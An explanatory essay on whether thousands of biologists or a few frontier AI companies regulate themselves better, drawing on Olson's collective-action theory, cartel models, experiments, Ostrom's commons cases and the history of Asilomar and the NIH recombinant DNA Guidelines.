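# Self-regulation by many biologists and by a few frontier AI companies

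## Who are the actors in biology and in frontier AI?

Practitioners in biology and frontier artificial intelligence (AI) have written many of their own safety rules. Thousands of laboratories in universities, hospitals and companies alter the DNA of living things. A handful of companies, called frontier AI companies, train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Both kinds of work can harm people who have no part in it, for example if a pathogen escapes from a laboratory or a capable model helps someone break into a computer network. Governments have so far left much of the prevention to the people who do the work.

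Self-regulation means rules that people or firms set for their own activity and enforce without a legal duty to do so. Companies that make DNA to order are an example. Customers send them genetic sequences, and US law did not require the companies to ask what the sequences were for. In 2009 several of these companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and then wrote a common protocol for screening orders, according to the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026). The US government issued its own non-binding screening guidance in 2010.

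Screening costs money, and a company that skips it can sell faster and cheaper while everyone shares the added danger. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each gains more by not cooperating. Suppose ten crews fish the same bay. A crew that keeps to a catch limit loses $3,000 a year in sales, but the fish it leaves in the water are worth $1,000 a year to each of the ten crews, itself included. If all ten keep to the limit, each is $7,000 a year better off than if none do. But a crew that breaks the limit while the other nine keep it is $9,000 better off. Whatever the others do, a crew gains an extra $2,000 by breaking the limit, so if each crew acts only for its own profit, none keeps to the limit and none gains. Breaking a cooperative arrangement to gain an advantage over those who keep it is called defection.

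### Counting the biologists

Nobody keeps a list of everyone who modifies DNA. The nearest thing in the United States is a register of institutional biosafety committees, the local panels that review experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US biomedical research, requires the institutions it supports to have such a committee. In 2004 an activist, Edward Hammond, asked 390 of these committees for their minutes. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) reports that by March 2022 three companies that run committees for a fee maintained more than 1,000 between them.

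Most of that growth came from clinics. Trials of gene therapies and of vaccines containing recombinant DNA spread from big academic hospitals to small medical practices, each of which needed a committee and hired a company to run it. Eisenman, Debold and Riddle (2021), in *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research*, put the share of registered committees under outside management at 35% in 2019 and 60% in 2021. All three worked for Advarra, which sells this management service, though the register is public.

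If 1,000 committees were about 60% of the total, the register held roughly 1,700 in 2022, and some 700 institutions ran their own. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the two figures are some months apart and other companies also run committees. The shift has probably gone further since. A hand count on 24 November 2026 of the page of NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committees* that covers names beginning with O and P found about 290 entries, and all but about 40 carried the name of a commercial operator.

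The number of registrations is also a poor proxy for the number of laboratories. NIH's *FAQs on Externally Administered IBCs* explains that the institution doing the research registers the committee, even if a company runs it. One institution may register several committees. Phoenix Children's Hospital appears three times on the O–P page, under three different operators. Princeton and Purdue appear once each, and each entry covers every laboratory on campus that does this kind of work. The register therefore overcounts clinics and badly undercounts academic laboratories, so it is safe to say there are thousands of academic laboratories even though the self-run committees number in the hundreds.

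The register misses some people altogether, because the rules behind it, the NIH Guidelines, are a condition of NIH funding. A successor policy would also be a condition of funding, according to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026). An institution that takes federal money for recombinant DNA research must apply the Guidelines to all such research on its premises, including privately funded projects, according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*. A company that takes none has no such duty. But Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, require anyone who does recombinant DNA research to maintain a committee, whoever funds the work.

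So the federal register includes only some synthetic biology startups (young companies that engineer organisms to make drugs, materials or chemicals). Its O–P page lists a few small biotechnology firms and Portal Innovations, which rents shared laboratory space to startups, so its entry may cover several companies. Private counts of the sector vary with the definition of synthetic biology. Community laboratories, where amateurs pay a membership fee to use shared equipment, are even harder to count. Most run on fees and donations, and no federal body has a reason to list them. Genspace in New York, which opened in 2010, is one of the oldest.

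Students are easier to count. In the International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition, teams design and build an engineered organism over a season and present it at a yearly meeting. iGEM's *The future of synthetic biology shines bright* (2024) counted over 400 teams and more than 4,500 attendees that year. The Public Health Agency of Canada (2026) also gives more than 400 teams for 2025, 18 of them Canadian. The organisers expected a similar number in Paris in November 2026, according to Paris je t'aime's listing, *iGEM Giant Jamboree 2026*. These counts leave out students who learn the same techniques in ordinary courses. They also don't show that a new set of students arrives each year, which matters for any system that relies on reputation.

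### Counting the AI companies

Three lists are available on the AI side, all short, and they do not agree.

The most technical of them uses the size of a training run, the computation that sets a model's internal numerical values from data. A common dividing line is 10^26 arithmetic operations, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used as a threshold for reporting to the government (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025). The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would cover only developers that train above the same line, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies seldom disclose the number of operations, so outsiders estimate it from the chips a company owns and how long it ran them. The research group Epoch AI, for example, estimated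 that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took between 4 and 5 × 10^26 operations. Any count of companies above the line relies on such estimates. The line also leaves out firms that get similar results from less computation, and it takes in more firms every year as chips improve.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to six. On 29 September 2026, a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. NDTV Profit's report of the signing (September 2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

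Each list has six companies, but only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are on both, so the two lists together cover eight. Nvidia is unusual among them because its main business is selling chips to the others. xAI signed the accord but was not among the Forum's six members of 2024. No Chinese developer is on either list, and neither is Mistral, the best-known European one. A claim that "the frontier companies" have agreed to something could therefore mean four, six or eight companies, even without counting any outside the United States.

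Even with every doubtful case included, frontier AI has far fewer actors than biology. The people who decide how the largest AI models are trained would fit around one table. Many more people run the biosafety committees of American universities, and they review the work of a still larger number of biologists.

### Why the numbers differ

Cost explains most of the gap. The ODIN, a US mail-order company, has sold kits for editing the DNA of harmless bacteria for less than $200. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that training OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 cost about $40 million in hardware and energy, counting only the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. That is more than 100,000 times the price of a kit. They found that the cost of training frontier models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected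 runs of more than $1 billion by 2027.

The comparison slightly overstates how open biology is. A kit does not give its buyer the skill to do anything dangerous, and a working research laboratory also has to pay for salaries, rent and safety staff. Laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest grade of containment, are so expensive and closely watched that only one private institution in the United States had one in 2022, according to Undark. The number of relevant biologists therefore depends on the hazard, because a great many people can clone a gene but far fewer can work with Ebola virus.

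Public money funds much of academic biology (the NIH alone had a budget of about $46 billion in 2022), while investors and company revenues pay for frontier AI training runs.

Publication habits have the same effect. Academic biologists advance by publishing methods that others can repeat, so new techniques spread quickly. Withholding a method is rare enough to cause a public dispute, as it did when a US advisory board recommended redactions to a 2012 paper on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. AI companies mostly keep their methods private. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, its training data and the computation used, citing competition and safety. There are exceptions in both fields, since biotechnology companies guard trade secrets and some AI developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.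 Still, a newcomer to frontier AI has to rediscover much of what the leaders did or hire someone who already knows it, whereas in biology a newcomer can read about it in published papers.

### Why biology serves as the precedent

AI researchers looking for a field that governed itself usually cite the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar in California. It followed a voluntary pause in some experiments and produced the recommendations behind the NIH Guidelines of 1976. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) calls the conference a canonical example of scientific self-governance and notes that people have invoked an "Asilomar moment" for nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, deliberately followed this precedent by bringing AI researchers to the same venue,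 and the meeting produced 23 "Asilomar AI Principles".

About 150 molecular biologists attended the Asilomar conference in 1975, by Sundaram's count. Recombinant DNA was then a new technique that few people used, and many of the people who mattered could meet in one place for three days. Asilomar is therefore weaker evidence than it looks about how thousands of scientists regulate themselves, and may be better evidence about what a small group who know each other well can do. The rules also did not stay purely voluntary, which further complicates the precedent. The NIH Guidelines are not law, but NIH can withdraw funding from an institution that ignores them, which makes the agency a gatekeeper whose consent many researchers need. No public funder has that role in frontier AI.

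In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium that ran on a chemically synthesised genome, and President Obama asked his Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues to examine the risks. The commission's report, *New Directions* (December 2010), called biology's approach "prudent vigilance". It proposed that officials and scientists keep assessing benefits and dangers before, during and after a project, and add rules only where the assessment shows a need. The report rejected both a moratorium, meaning an agreed temporary stop to a defined kind of work, and letting the science run until something went wrong. The commission saw no need for new laws or agencies at that stage. It relied on existing regulators to coordinate better, and on researchers and their institutions to regulate themselves.

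The commission added that if later reviews found serious gaps, the government should consider making controls mandatory for all researchers, whether or not they worked in an institution and whoever funded them. The case for waiting under prudent vigilance therefore depends on somebody monitoring the field. Critics, including environmental groups such as Friends of the Earth, thought the monitoring would be too weak and wanted a moratorium on releasing or selling synthetic organisms until specific rules existed.

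The doctrine is appealing for AI because it fits a technology whose dangers are uncertain and whose benefits people want soon. But it is difficult to apply because governments lack ready access to the companies' work. A government can monitor biology by reading journals and grant applications, and it pays for much of the research. To monitor a frontier AI company, it needs either the company's permission or a law.

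### Two opposing hypotheses

One hypothesis is that voluntary coordination is easier for AI companies than it was for biologists because there are so few companies. Eight firms can track one another's conduct and respond to a broken promise. They also have a shared reputation to protect, because one company's accident can damage the public standing of the whole industry. If this is right, AI companies will keep their commitments to each other, and a company that breaks one will face visible consequences.

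The opposing hypothesis is that these few companies are badly placed to cooperate because they are racing. Each may fear that a rival will get ahead while it pauses for safety, and the reward for getting there first may be very large. Competition law also limits what rivals may agree to. On this view, companies would honor their commitments while they are easy to keep and abandon them when a competitor gains ground. Having so few companies would make this worse, because each can easily see when another is ahead.

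Biology and frontier AI differ in much more than the number of actors, so a simple comparison can't show whether that number affects how well self-regulation works. Biology has a public funder that can cut off money, a habit of publication, and rewards that go mostly to individual careers. Frontier AI has none of these to the same degree. If biologists turn out to have kept their rules better, the reason might be NIH's control of funding rather than the number of biologists. Stronger evidence will come from inside each field: whether biology's rules held better where few laboratories could do the work, and whether AI companies kept their promises when that meant giving something up.

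## Why might a small group cooperate more easily than a large one?

The hypothesis that small groups cooperate more easily goes back to the American economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued, against a common assumption among social scientists of his day, that the members of a large group usually won't act together to further a shared interest, even if they all agree on the goal and on how to reach it. Each member gets only a small share of the benefit of their own effort, and nobody notices if they make none. In a small group, each member keeps a larger share, and the others can see who isn't contributing.

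### Larger shares

In the fishing example, each crew's restraint cost it $3,000 a year and was worth $10,000 to the ten crews together. If four crews shared the same $10,000 equally, each would get back $2,500 from its own restraint and still lose $500 by holding back. With three crews, each would get back $3,333 and come out ahead even if the other two ignored the limit. Olson's rule is that a member will provide a shared good alone if its fraction of the group's gain exceeds the cost divided by that gain. Here the cost is 30% of the gain, so a crew will hold back on its own if it gets more than 30% of the benefit.

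The rule is about each member's share, which depends only partly on the size of the group. If one crew took 40% of the fish in a bay with a hundred crews, it would keep to the limit by itself. Olson therefore expected unequal groups to provide more than equal ones of the same size. He also expected the largest member to pay too much of the cost, because once it has provided what it wants for itself, the others have no reason to add anything. He called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. By this logic, the AI company with the most to lose from an accident in the industry might pay for safety research that its rivals then use for free. It would still pay for less than the industry needs, because it ignores what the research is worth to the others.

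### Being noticed

In most groups, no member has a large enough share to act alone. Olson's explanation for cooperation in these groups relied on members noticing whether others contribute. Suppose five companies share the bill for a joint testing body and one stops paying. The other four companies' bills rise by a quarter, and they may stop paying too. The first company can foresee this, so it may decide to keep paying. If one of a thousand laboratories stops paying, the others' bills rise by 0.1%, and nobody changes their plans. David Hume had made a similar point in the 18th century, in a passage Olson cites. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people could hardly manage it.

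A member of the group of five who might leave faces a strategic problem, and Olson thought theory could not predict the outcome: "He might; or he might not." People sometimes credit him with a stronger claim. He was much more confident that large groups need either coercion or some private reward for those who contribute. He also conceded that whether members notice an absence depends on the information they have. A group that publishes who has contributed can reveal absences that would otherwise go unnoticed.

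### An objection about costs

The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell thought the argument about shares was right only for some goods. Their 1988 paper, *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, gives the example of a university department whose members buy shared computer terminals with their own grants. A department of ten needs five terminals and a department of a hundred needs fifty. In the small department, a $500 terminal gives its buyer a tenth of full access, so it is worth buying only if the buyer values full access at more than $5,000. In the large one, the buyer gets a hundredth and would have to value full access at more than $50,000. Olson's conclusion holds here because the cost of the good grows with the number of users.

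A software licence that covers the whole computer is different, because it costs the same however many people use it. Someone who wants it badly enough will buy it regardless of who else benefits. A larger group is more likely to include such a person, and so more likely to get the software. Oliver and Marwell calculated this effect for connections to an early computer network. If one user in a hundred is willing and able to pay the whole fee, about 10% of sites with ten users will connect, about 60% of sites with a hundred, and virtually all sites with a thousand.

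Writing a safety protocol costs about the same whether ten laboratories use it or ten thousand, and a few gene-synthesis companies were enough to write one for screening orders. But every laboratory that follows a protocol bears a cost. A large field should therefore have little trouble producing good rules but much more trouble getting everyone to follow them.

### Keeping a promise year after year

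Olson mostly treated contributing as a single decision. But companies and laboratories deal with each other for years, so a member may keep a promise today to avoid losing the others' cooperation later. Economists have studied this mainly among firms that cooperate to keep prices high, which harms customers. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) defines tacit collusion as the ability of a few firms to coordinate on higher prices or profits without an explicit agreement. Courts will not enforce such an understanding, and they will not enforce most voluntary safety promises either.

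Suppose n equal firms share a total profit of V each year as long as they all keep the price high. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one year from now is worth today. A firm that expects cooperation to last forever values it at

V/n + d × V/n + d² × V/n + … = V / (n(1 − d)).

A firm that undercuts the others by a cent takes every customer and earns all of V for one year. The others respond by cutting their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything after that. Defection is therefore worth V. The firm keeps its promise if

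V / (n(1 − d)) ≥ V, which simplifies to d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To keep cooperating, three firms need a discount factor of at least 0.67, six need 0.83, and a thousand need 0.999. This means six firms can cooperate if none requires a return of more than 20% a year, but a thousand can do so only if none requires more than about 0.1%, which is less than almost any business would accept.

For example, suppose six firms split $60 million a year equally. With a discount factor of 0.9, a firm values its $10 million a year at $100 million, which is more than the $60 million it could take by cheating. With a discount factor of 0.8, it values the same income at only $50 million, so it cheats.

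The discount factor also has to include the chance that the arrangement will still matter next year. A firm might value a dollar received in a year at 0.95 dollars today, but see a one-in-five chance that a rival will have permanently won the market by then. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, which is enough to sustain cooperation among three firms but not among six. An AI race could undo the advantage of small numbers by lowering this factor.

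So far the cheat has earned V for only one year. If the others take k years to find out, the cheat earns V in each of those years, and the condition becomes d^k ≥ 1 − 1/n. The table gives the minimum discount factor each group then needs.

| Number of firms | Others find out after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.9997 |

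The number of firms matters less if a larger group can watch its members more closely. For example, six firms that need one year to catch a cheat are better placed to cooperate than three that need four.

### When the shared good is safety

Group size matters so much in the price model because it determines how much a cheat can gain. A cheat takes six times its normal share in a group of six, and a thousand times its normal share in a group of a thousand. But a laboratory that skips its safety checks saves only the cost of the checks, which does not depend on how many other laboratories there are.

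The fishing example is closer to this case. With ten crews, a crew that breaks the limit gains $9,000 instead of $7,000 that year. If the others then give up on the limit, it loses the $7,000 it would have gained in every later year. Keeping to the limit is therefore the better choice if d is at least 2,000/9,000, or about 0.22. With a thousand crews and the same $10,000 of benefit from each crew's restraint, the threshold rises only to 0.30, whereas in the price model it would rise from 0.9 to 0.999.

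So if the temptation to cheat were the only problem, a thousand crews would not be much harder to hold together than ten. But the threat that deters cheating works only if the crews really would abandon the limit because one of them broke it. In the group of a thousand, one cheat costs each of the others $10 a year, and to punish it they would have to give up the $6,990 a year that each still gains, so they are much more likely to ignore it. Olson's remark about noticing therefore still holds, even though the 1 − 1/n formula does not apply here.

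Retaliating in kind is a bad idea when the shared good is safety. If one laboratory cuts corners on containment, the others don't make the public safer by doing the same. A safety agreement needs penalties that fall only on the offender, such as expulsion or loss of funding, so somebody has to identify the offender. This is harder than in an agreement on prices, where a firm that is undercut loses customers and looks for the reason. A skipped test harms nobody until there is an accident, so the others may not find out for many years.

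### Why a firm might not join

A firm can also decline to make the promise at all. In *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition* (1973), the German economist Reinhard Selten asked how many firms could form a cartel if joining were voluntary. He assumed that nobody could break an agreement once it was made. His game has three stages. First, each firm decides whether to take part in the bargaining, without knowing what the others will do. Then the firms that take part can agree on limits to their output. Finally, every firm, inside or outside the cartel, chooses how much to produce.

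Selten chose his units so that the profit on each item sold equals 1 minus the industry's total output. The firms' joint profit is highest when they produce 1/2 in total, which earns them 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If all n firms join, each earns 1/(4n). If one stays out while the rest still produce 1/2 between them, it does best by producing 1/4. This lowers the profit per item to 1/4, so the outsider earns 1/16. With four firms, a member also earns 1/16, so nobody gains by staying out. With five, a member earns only 1/20, so a firm earns more by staying out.

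In Selten's solution, the chance that a working cartel forms falls abruptly as the number of firms grows. It is 100% with two, three or four firms, 22% with five, 1.3% with six, and below 0.01% with ten or more. If four of five firms joined and one stayed out, the four would each earn 0.0312 and the outsider 0.0625, all more than the average of 0.0304 in Selten's solution. But no firm has more reason than the others to accept the smaller reward.

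The United States has between four and eight frontier AI companies, depending on who is counted, but Selten's line is not a reliable way to classify the industry as a small or large group. He assumed identical firms with simple cost and demand curves, and he expected the line to fall elsewhere under other assumptions. His explanation still applies, though. Even a perfectly enforced agreement can fail if the members' restraint benefits those who stay outside it.

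How much better a small group does depends on the good it seeks. Olson distinguished goods such as a higher price from goods such as a tax cut. When a cartel sells less to raise the price, firms outside it get the higher price and take over the sales its members give up. A cartel therefore usually needs nearly every firm in the market, so each one can hold out for a better deal. One more beneficiary of a tax cut takes little or nothing from the others, and a group can lobby for the cut even if some beneficiaries don't join. Safety work in academic biology is mostly like the tax cut, although laboratories do compete to publish first. A safety agreement among AI companies is more like a price cartel, because a company that skips tests to release a model earlier may take its rivals' customers.

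### Laboratory markets

Experimenters have tested these ideas by paying volunteers to act as firms. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, set up markets of two, three, four and five firms under otherwise similar rules. In each round every participant chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. As benchmarks, four firms would produce a total of 1/2 in Selten's units if they cooperated perfectly and 4/5 if each maximized its own profit.

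In some two-firm markets, the firms held output down and shared the higher profit. Three-firm markets tended to produce about as much as independent firms would. Firms in markets of four or five never cooperated, and some of these markets produced so much that almost no profit was left. The line between few and many was therefore lower than Selten's, which is unsurprising because these participants could not sign binding agreements.

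Larger groups may not learn to cooperate even when their members have more time to build trust. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth followed up an experiment in which markets had slowly become more cooperative over 1,200 periods. They got the same result with two firms, but with four, no market became permanently cooperative, and average output stayed above the level for independent firms throughout.

Most other experiments have had similar results. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021), one found more cooperation as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two, and another found more with two firms than with three. Both results come from treatments in which participants could not communicate, and in the second experiment the difference was not significant when the participants were managers. Research on real cartels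 is less consistent, and some studies find cartels more often in industries with more firms.

These experiments are evidence against treating six or eight companies as a small group. But the participants were strangers making anonymous choices for small sums, and they could not explain themselves or ask what a rival was doing. The heads of AI companies know each other, make promises in public and hire each other's staff. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what small groups achieve without talking than of what a few companies can do when they talk.

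### When one member is enough to cause harm

The defections described so far each do a little damage, but one person acting alone can cause some harms. Suppose several laboratories separately discover how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, and each must decide whether to publish. All of them mean well, but they judge the risk differently. If the most optimistic one publishes, the method becomes public, even if all the others think publishing is a terrible idea. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article in *Social Epistemology*. The more actors who can take a harmful step alone, the more likely it is that one of them misjudges the risk and takes it.

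If each actor has a 1% chance of making the mistake, independently of the others, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 5% for five actors, 63% for a hundred and over 99.9% for a thousand. Oliver and Marwell's calculation for the computer network has the same form. A large group is almost sure to include somebody willing to pay for everyone, but also somebody willing to publish.

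Probably the best argument for small groups is that they have fewer members who might take a harmful step, even if no one is selfish. This assumes that members of small and large groups are about equally likely to take that step. If six AI companies each have a 15% chance of taking it, the risk that at least one does is about 63%, roughly the same as for a hundred laboratories with a 1% chance each. Pressure from rivals could well make that much difference. The chances also aren't independent. Once one company releases a risky product, the others may feel freer to follow, while biologists who read the same guidelines may all hold back or all make the same mistake.

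Bostrom and his co-authors proposed that people who can each act alone should defer to the group to some extent. A scientist who learns that 99 others had the same result and kept quiet has evidence that publishing is unwise. Discussing the decision beforehand or voting on it makes deferring easier. Both are more practical among six companies than among a thousand laboratories, many of which don't know that the others have the result.

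The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a related problem in 1983. He imagined a low-lying circular island where each family owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along its own shore. The sea comes in at the lowest point of the wall, so the least careful family determines how well everyone is protected. He called this kind of protection a weakest-link public good. The laboratory with the worst containment plays a somewhat similar role in biology, and the company with the worst security may do so in AI.

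Weakest-link goods remove much of the temptation to free-ride. A family that builds its wall lower than the rest gets a flooded island, so it has good reason to match the others. But a family gains nothing by building higher than the lowest wall, and it has to guess how high that will be. In a 1990 experiment, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil asked people to choose an effort level from 1 to 7 over several rounds and paid them according to the lowest choice in their group, minus a charge for their own effort. Everyone earned the most if everyone chose 7. In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice soon fell to 1 and stayed there. When the same two people stayed together for every round, most pairs settled on 7.

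This is better evidence than the market experiments that small groups cooperate more easily, and it suggests a different remedy. If laboratories cut corners because they expect others to do so, they may need reassurance more than punishment. The better-equipped members also have a selfish reason to help the weakest improve their precautions. In practice, however, safety rarely depends only on the least careful member. One careless laboratory among a thousand is much less dangerous than five hundred, so the careful ones still reduce the risk.

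### Large groups that govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom noted that Olson's claim about large groups became known as the "zero contribution thesis". She spent much of her career showing that it was too strong. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) covers communities of about 50 to 15,000 members that shared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation water. Some failed, but others had kept their own rules for centuries.

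The farmers who irrigate the plain around Valencia in Spain are one of her successful cases. There are thousands of them, far more than Olson's theory would seem to allow. They are divided by canal, and the farmers on each one elect their own officials and employ guards. A water court of the canals' representatives meets weekly to hear accusations. Much of the monitoring takes no extra work, because the farmer next in line for water is waiting nearby and has good reason to notice if a neighbour takes too much. Penalties tend to be small for a first offence and rise for repeat offenders.

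Large groups of this kind work because they are made up of small ones. US biology works in roughly the same way, since each campus biosafety committee reviews people it can visit. But the farmers have advantages that biologists lack. Their land can't move, so the same families deal with each other for generations, whereas new students enter biology every year. Farmers can also see the water they share. And a farmer who cheats harms neighbours who know where he lives, while a laboratory accident may harm strangers on another continent. Ostrom's cases show that a large group can govern itself, but only after many conditions have been met.

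A researcher named Loke compared six historical attempts at self-governance in science and technology. Loke judged the most successful to be the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and the 1939 effort by Leo Szilard and other physicists to keep research relevant to an atomic bomb out of print. Five things seemed to help: a danger that people could easily picture, a threat of clumsy government regulation if scientists did nothing, a small field, support from gatekeepers such as journals, and support from scientists with established reputations.

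Loke was right to be wary of drawing firm conclusions, because six cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors, especially when the successes tend to have several of them at once. Asilomar, for example, had a small field, eminent scientists and a gatekeeper. AI companies also have a small field, and perhaps the threat of regulation, but no obvious gatekeeper.

The physicists' experience suggests that a small field was not enough by itself to ensure cooperation. Only a few laboratories in the world could do the relevant work on uranium in early 1939. Szilard asked them to hold back their results, and most of the people he approached were willing, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published in April. The other laboratories then saw little point in silence and published too. Secrecy held better from 1940, when a committee of American scientists arranged with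 journal editors to review fission papers before publication and hold back the sensitive ones.

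## How well have thousands of biologists regulated themselves?

In April 1974 eight scientists met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to decide whether to ask biologists everywhere to stop some experiments. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes physicists' secrecy about uranium as the closest thing the eight scientists had to a precedent. Biologists have since tried several more times to limit their own work, in groups ranging from a few dozen people to a whole discipline. Some of these limits held, and others failed almost at once.

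### The pause of 1974

The worry went back to 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and an instructor there, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. Berg asked other scientists for their opinions and postponed the experiment.

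By 1973 such experiments were much easier. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA the same enzyme has cut. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to join two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and grew the result in *E. coli*. Biologists who heard about this work at a conference in June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy asked Berg to take charge, and he called the meeting at MIT.

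In July 1974, Berg and ten others published a request that scientists throughout the world put off two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), by a man who became director of the NIH after the request, describes them. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. The group disagreed about a third kind, which put animal DNA into bacteria, and asked colleagues only to weigh it carefully.

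According to *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025), only a handful of laboratories could do this work at the time. Boyer, Cohen and Berg ran three of them, and all three signed. Boyer and Cohen had a lot to lose by waiting, since they applied for a patent on their technique the same year. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama who had not signed, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he had already begun.

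The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. No violation is known, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission. A funder and a supplier helped the scientists keep to it. Britain's Medical Research Council, which paid for much of the relevant work there, essentially banned the experiments. A company that sold cutting enzymes enclosed a notice with at least one order, making the sale conditional on not using them for the experiments in the letter. Nobody inspected laboratories, though, so a breach might have gone unnoticed.

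### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

The Asilomar conference had to decide what would replace the moratorium. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for ending it without the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

Two things helped the participants agree. One was grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade, so that nobody had to vote for or against the whole field. Berg later gave this most of the credit. The other was an evening session with lawyers, who explained how an injured technician or neighbour might sue and suggested that the Department of Labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson thought this session made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun.

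The final vote was overwhelmingly in favour of the rules, with four or five people against. At least two of them, Watson and Cohen, were among the eleven people who had asked for the pause.

These rules had four levels of containment. The lowest was ordinary good practice for a clinical laboratory, such as not eating at the bench. The highest required airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. For riskier work, biologists also had to use bacteria and plasmids that could barely survive outside the laboratory. The rules banned the most dangerous experiments.

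An NIH committee adopted these recommendations within a day as interim rules for the laboratories NIH supported. Its first draft of permanent rules was widely seen as weaker, and many scientists pushed for stricter ones. Berg and others from Asilomar criticised the draft, 48 biologists signed a joint protest, and the committee tightened it before NIH issued the Guidelines in June 1976.

The rules now applied to many more people. NIH sent the Guidelines to more than 25,000 grant holders, according to the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), a federal ruling on a researcher who broke them. Most of these people probably never joined two pieces of DNA, but any of them could now start doing so. NIH could punish violations only through its funding, and it had too few staff to check what laboratories were doing.

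Scientists also had reason to fear that Congress would impose something worse. Its members had introduced two bills to regulate the research by March 1977 and introduced fourteen more in the next few years, though none passed. NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, after several scientific workshops had concluded that the worst fears about the research were unfounded.

### The known breaches

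Cook-Deegan, writing in the 1990s, knew of two violations of the Guidelines. One took place at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where laboratories were competing with others to clone the first mammalian genes.

Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher who had been in the United States for six months, was trying to copy the rat insulin gene in bacteria. In January 1977 the NIH committee approved a new plasmid, but the Guidelines also required the NIH director to certify it, which he had not yet done. Ullrich heard about the approval by phone, through another laboratory, and apparently thought it was enough for him to use the plasmid. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the gene for growth hormone. By 4 February, when the laboratory met, Ullrich knew that the plasmid was not certified. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his head of department had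 spoken to a senior NIH official. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid, and in May the laboratory directors announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the first attempt.

The public learned of the breach on 30 September from a reporter at *Science*. According to the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977), other scientists began asking how the group had worked so fast under such strict rules, when a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar experiments. The university and NIH both investigated and took no further action. The plasmid turned out to be safer than the certified one Ullrich used instead. But in 1995 a federal judge in a patent case found facts that these investigations had missed, and Cook-Deegan thought the ruling cast doubt on how thorough they had been.

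A second accusation in 1977 came from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, which used the Freedom of Information Act to show that NIH had no formal safety agreement on file for Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School. Thomas had openly called the dangers imaginary. Investigators concluded that he had followed the containment rules and that the missing document was a bureaucratic mix-up, but NIH still held up his grants for recombinant DNA work for five months. Because Thomas thought the rules were pointless, his compliance is better evidence that the Guidelines worked than compliance by people who believed in them.

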